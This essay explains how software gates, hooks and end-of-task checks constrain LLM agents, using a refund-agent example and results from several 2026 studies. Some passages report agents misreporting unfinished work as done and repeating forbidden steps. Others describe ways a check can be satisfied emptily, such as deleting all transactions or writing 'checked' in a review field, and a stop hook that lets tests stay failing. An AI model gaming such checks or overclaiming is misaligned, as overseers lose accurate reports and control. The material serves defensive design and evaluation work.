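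However, replays leave out the people around the agent. Suppose the refund agent's review has no effect on its payments, but the shop's staff see "reviewed" beside each one and stop checking the accounts themselves. Removing the review in a replay would leave the agent's decisions unchanged, so a tester would call the step empty, even though it would have made things worse in the shop. Finding such effects takes the slower methods that researchers have used in hospitals, including watching what people do when a record shows that someone has already checked.

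## Trials of steps that can block an action

A gate is a software-enforced check that must pass before an action can go ahead. To turn the refund agent's written review into a gate, the shop could make the agent submit a checklist with every payment request. A program would refuse the payment if the agent had marked yes for an earlier refund, and send the agent the reason. The agent could then try something else.

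Users can add gates to many coding agents through hooks, which are commands that the scaffold runs at fixed points in its loop. According to *YUL* (2026), a paper on coding-agent security, hooks run whether or not the model would have chosen to run them. If a hook blocks a tool call, the model receives the hook's message instead of the tool's result. Gates can only block actions, so a gate can stop the refund agent from paying twice but can't make it pay a customer who is owed a refund.

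### When a program reads the checklist

Somov and colleagues, whose models often kept their answers after the checklist was edited, also tested a version in which a program worked out the answer. In chemistry grading, for example, the model passed its list of true and false entries to a tool, which calculated the grade. With the tool, in most combinations of model and task, the share of answers that matched the checklist both before and after the edit came within 3 points of the share that matched before it. The main exceptions were two small models on chemistry grading, Gemma-2 2B (a gap of 26 points) and Falcon-3 3B (18 points), which seem to have had trouble writing the list in the form the tool required.

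The design guarantees much of this result. Once a program computes the answer, the model only has to copy the checklist, and the measure only tests whether it did. The models could still have overridden an edit by passing on a different checklist, but they rarely did. The checklist therefore affects the answer, but so do any errors in it. In the earlier code example, a trace with a false 7 now leads to an output of 14, although the program being traced returns 8.

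The experiment also does not show whether the models filled in the checklists well. Without the tool, they gave the right chemistry grade in only 28% of cases. Some of the wrong grades came from arithmetic errors, which the tool prevents, but it still returns a wrong grade if the model fills in the checklist incorrectly.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. In the tool comparison, Qwen-3 8B has a gap of 63 points on fact-checking without the tool, but in the paper's main results the gap is 41 points. A model that fails consistently can also have a gap near zero. In the main results, Llama-3.2 3B had no gap on table checking because its answers never matched its queries, before or after editing.

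### Showing, telling and enforcing

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared a gate with weaker ways of giving an agent the same information. The agent ran a simulated purchasing project over 44 turns. It had to carry out each step once, on request, unless the step was blocked or cancelled. Some requests were traps, such as a second mention of a finished step with a new order number. The table shows the share of 128 ten-step projects that the agent completed without a mistake.

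| What the agent had | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction and a gate | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The checklist often failed because the agent repeated a step it could see was marked as done. The gate made such repeats impossible, so the high scores with the gate are weak evidence about the agent. A program with no memory that tried to carry out every request would score 99% with the same gate.

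The gate's lead over the plain instruction in the table depends partly on how the researchers scored replies. They counted a refusal as an action if it quoted the step's codes. When they counted such replies as refusals instead, the gate was no longer reliably better than the instruction for Qwen3-235B. With reasoning, the gate and the instruction did not differ reliably under either scoring method.

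A step can also affect the result even if it cannot block an action. When Qwen3-235B kept its own status list, which nothing checked, it completed 70% of the projects, compared with 55% when it had the accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state of a task influences a model more than reading it.

They also built a gate from the airline policy in τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. The gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, because that model rarely tried to make forbidden changes.

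### Releasing a procedure one step at a time

Software can also control the order of the work. In *One Step at a Time*, a server holds a written business procedure and sends the agent the next instruction only after the agent reports that it has finished the current one. The study tested four models on 12 procedures and compared this method with giving the agent the whole procedure at the start. It counted a correct answer as "grounded" if the agent had called at least half of the tools the procedure required.

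| Model | Grounded answers, whole procedure | Grounded answers, one step at a time | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 61.0% | 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 84.8% | 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Ministral, the smallest model, gained 6.5 points in grounded answers. Only 2.3 of those points were additional correct answers, an increase that could be due to chance. The other 4.2 reflect a fall in correct answers reached without following the procedure. An auditor would value that change, but a customer who only sees the answer wouldn't notice it.

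When the steps were released one by one, the three stronger models gave fewer correct answers, and all three drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The models could no longer look ahead or take shortcuts that happened to work. Losses in grounded answers were largest in procedures that branch, averaging 21.6 points across the four models for video classification. The largest gain, 39.8 points, was in detecting faked web traffic, where agents had often skipped the procedure. Releasing the steps one by one also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much.

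This server enforces the steps only weakly, because it moves to the next one when the agent reports a step as complete. The compliance measure is also limited, because it counts which tools the agent called but not whether the agent used what they returned. Compliance fell slightly under a stricter standard that required every expected tool, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5.

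### Blocking a single action

Gates are most useful where one wrong action can't be undone. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple experiments, the agent uses a "focus" command to commit to an object. Focusing on the wrong one can end the task with a score of −100. In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose software refuses a focus command if its preconditions are not met. The software also blocks invalid actions and repeated actions that achieve nothing.

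The agent attempted 241 tasks with these checks and again without them. Without the checks, it issued a focus command in 30 tasks that the rules would have blocked, and 16 tasks ended in a fatal error that had not done so with the checks. The agent attempted each task only once under each condition, so some of the 16 may be due to chance. But 12 of them ended at the command that the check would have refused, which is strong evidence that the missing check mattered.

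All 16 were among the 30 tasks with a forbidden command, so in the other 14 the command did not cause a new fatal failure. A count of blocked actions can therefore overstate what a gate prevents. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a gate on customer-service agents, and the difference there may be far larger. Two versions of the gate stopped 1,702 calls in total, but a replay of the runs without a gate found only 33 forbidden calls that had definitely changed anything. Many of the stopped calls may have been repeat attempts or calls that would have failed anyway.

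Wang and colleagues also describe how they came to use checks in the household game from the ReAct experiments. One task called for a mug, and the agent took a cup, although its context included written guidance on exactly this point. In nine of the 13 failed runs they examined, the agent had not followed guidance it had received. Claude Opus 5, the model revising the scaffold, then turned the rule into a check. A later set of checks raised the number of completed tasks from 21 to 31 out of 32 in each of two trials. Adding new written guidance as well brought no further gain. These tasks came from the set used to develop the checks, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

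### Checks at the end of a task

A gate can also stop an agent from finishing too early. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for small models that does not let an agent finish if the agent has done no work, tests fail, its plan is incomplete, or its summary does not match the files it produced. With a two-billion-parameter model on 18 new tasks, the average score was 0.861 with all six end-of-task measures and 0.710 with five of them switched off, a difference of 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246).

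Wang and Huang then tested whether a written instruction could replace the gate. The instruction was to reread the task, verify every required file and continue if anything was missing. They gave it to Mingbird and three other scaffolds, and Mingbird's lead over the others did not change detectably. They conclude that the instruction cannot replace the gate. This is plausible, but the other scaffolds differ from Mingbird in many ways, and they ran each task only once. A better test would add the instruction to Mingbird with its checks switched off.

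Hooks that run when the agent tries to stop can add a similar check to existing coding agents. A sample script on claudefa.st, a website with guides to Claude Code, runs a project's tests and sends the agent back to work if they fail. To avoid an endless loop, the script lets the agent stop without testing again if the hook has already sent it back once. The agent could therefore finish on its second attempt with the tests still failing, although according to the site, Claude cannot stop until they pass.

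A check that stops an agent from finishing can trap it in a loop if the agent cannot fix the fault. The stop hook in *StateM* (2026) returns a list of unmet obligations each time the agent tries to stop, and the paper recommends limits on retries, time and cost. *StateM* also lets the agent stop if something outside the agent's control is blocking the work. If a limit ends the run, the software should record the run as a failure, because the agent's report may otherwise present it as a success.

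Hooks have two other weaknesses, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On most events, if a hook crashes, the action goes ahead unless the user has chosen otherwise. And a hook that runs after an action cannot undo the action's effects outside the program. For the refund agent, a check at the end of the task would come too late to stop the payment.

Agents usually do something when their work is sent back, though how much depends on the message. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* reports that agents changed files in 38–66% of runs after an automated request to inspect their changes, and in 86–96% after a user rejected the work. These figures count any change to the files, including changes that may have made the work worse.

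### Facts that do not reach the gate

A gate that relies on an agent's report can act only on what the report contains. This is a particular problem when several agents share a task. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) simulated a bank's checks on its customers, in which an agent might have to freeze an account or pass a case to a person. They compared a single agent with a pipeline of agents and with a coordinator that delegates to helpers. The table shows how often an important fact was lost when it had to pass through two handoffs.

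| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Coordinator and helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 22 of 26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 18 |

Every agent had the bank's full policy in its instructions, but the handoffs lost the facts that determined which rule applied. As a result, the deciding agent failed to forward a risky case when the missing fact was a warning sign, and forwarded a harmless one when the missing fact would have cleared the customer.

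The single agent's zeros are true by definition because it has no handoffs. The counts are also small, and the software searched each summary for set terms, so it may have missed facts worded differently. More importantly, the agents handled only 8 of 596 cases fully correctly, whatever the arrangement, so losing facts was clearly not their only problem. GPT-4.1 mini's results suggest that better models lose far fewer facts.

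Li and Wang propose rules for what a handoff must contain but do not test them. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) describes a gate that rejects handoffs that omit a binding requirement. In development tests, it accepted all 12 correct lists of requirements and rejected 14 of 24 model-written lists. The refund shop could avoid part of the problem by having its gate look up earlier refunds in the order database. The gate would then work even if the agent's review were empty.

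### Showing that a rule was in force

Even a well-designed gate does nothing in a session where it is switched off, and the finished work may not show that it was off. Kainan and Hershman (2026) argue in *Agentic process evidence* that a coding agent that never loads the company's rules can still produce a normal-looking commit (a saved set of changes to a program). The commit does not show which rules applied while the agent was working or whether anyone checked them.

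Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose attaching a signed record to each commit. The record would identify the agent, its model and tools, the policies it received, the person responsible and the full session logs. A second gate, outside the agent's control, would check this record before the company used the code, and would block the commit if the record was missing. Blocking in that case matters because some systems count a check that did not run as a success. On the code-hosting site GitHub, for example, a required check with the status "skipped" counts as passed.

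The paper proposes a design but reports no results from using it. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record since the software signed it, but the record could still be incomplete or false. The agent must therefore have no control over the software that collects the logs. The workflow in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) does not meet this standard, because the main agent runs one of the checks and records its result.

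*Rebuild Dossier* (2026) uses a simpler version of the idea. Its hook writes the time and a running count to a small file whenever it runs. The researchers added this after trials in which they could not tell whether the hooks had been active, so a run with no violations could have meant either that the agent obeyed the rules or that the hooks were not running.

### False alarms, delay and wrong information

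A gate can block legitimate work. The first version of the household-game check stopped the agent from picking up a lamp it needed as a tool, because the lamp was not the object named in the task. AgentDojo tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in their data. In one part of it, the gate described in *NOMOS* (2026) lowered success on legitimate tasks by 76 percentage points. According to the paper, legitimate work there can have exactly the same form as an attack, so a rule based on form cannot tell them apart. The paper's gate improved results on airline tasks, where breaking the policy also meant failing the task.

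How a gate refuses an action also affects how many tasks agents complete and how accurately they report their work. In *LEANGUARD*, customer-service agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a gate, 70.9% with a gate that explained its refusals, and 68.9% with one that gave no explanation. Only the drop to 68.9% is unlikely to be chance. In the purchasing projects, the gate refused 86 of Qwen3.6-35B's actions. In 70 of those cases, the user got a message that read as if the work was done, because the agent learned of the refusal only on the next turn. Notifying the agent in the same turn eliminated this overclaiming.

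Gates also depend on correct information. When Zhang and colleagues introduced an average of 0.8 errors per project into the gate's record of finished and blocked steps, the share of flawless projects fell from 98% to 72%. On another set, rewording the user's requests lowered that share from 100% to 78%, because the software sometimes matched a request to the wrong step. The rewording did not affect agents that had only the conversation. In a different test, which required the agent to recognise from ordinary text when a reminder was due, a gate refused about 22 of Qwen3.6-35B's choices per run, 17 of which were correct. The model scored 55% with that gate and 63% with no help.

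A step that blocks actions can become less worthwhile as the model improves. In the refund example, suppose the hold on high-risk payments stops 15 of the 20 wrong payments and delays 19 sound ones. The shop reviews 34 payments to stop 15 errors, or about 2.3 per error. If a better agent makes only 2 wrong payments but still labels the same 19 sound ones high-risk, the shop reviews up to 21 payments to stop at most 2 errors, or more than ten per error. That may still be worthwhile for large refunds, but probably not for a refund on a pair of headphones.

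### Gates that pass on empty content

Some gates let through work that contains nothing at all. *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls a gate vacuous if its condition holds when the thing it is supposed to check is missing or empty. One example is a bookkeeping task whose gate required two things:

total debits = total credits

every transaction has a category

If a gate requires that the totals match and that every transaction has a category, an agent can satisfy both conditions by deleting all the transactions. Both totals are then zero, and no transaction is left without a category. Reviewers are unlikely to notice the fault because each condition is reasonable by itself. The paper reports 47 such gates in a published catalogue and another 14 in its own tests.

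Another gate was supposed to detect invented legal citations, but it checked only citations written in a certain format. When a document cited a case in another format, the gate found nothing to check and passed the document.

A gate that only requires the refund agent's review field to contain text has much the same fault, since the agent can write "checked" and pay. The shop could require a specific entry, such as the date the agent opened the order record, but the agent could invent one unless the software compares it with the log. A tester can find many of these faults without running the agent, by submitting refunds with a blank review, a missing order record or a review copied from another customer, and seeing which the gate allows.
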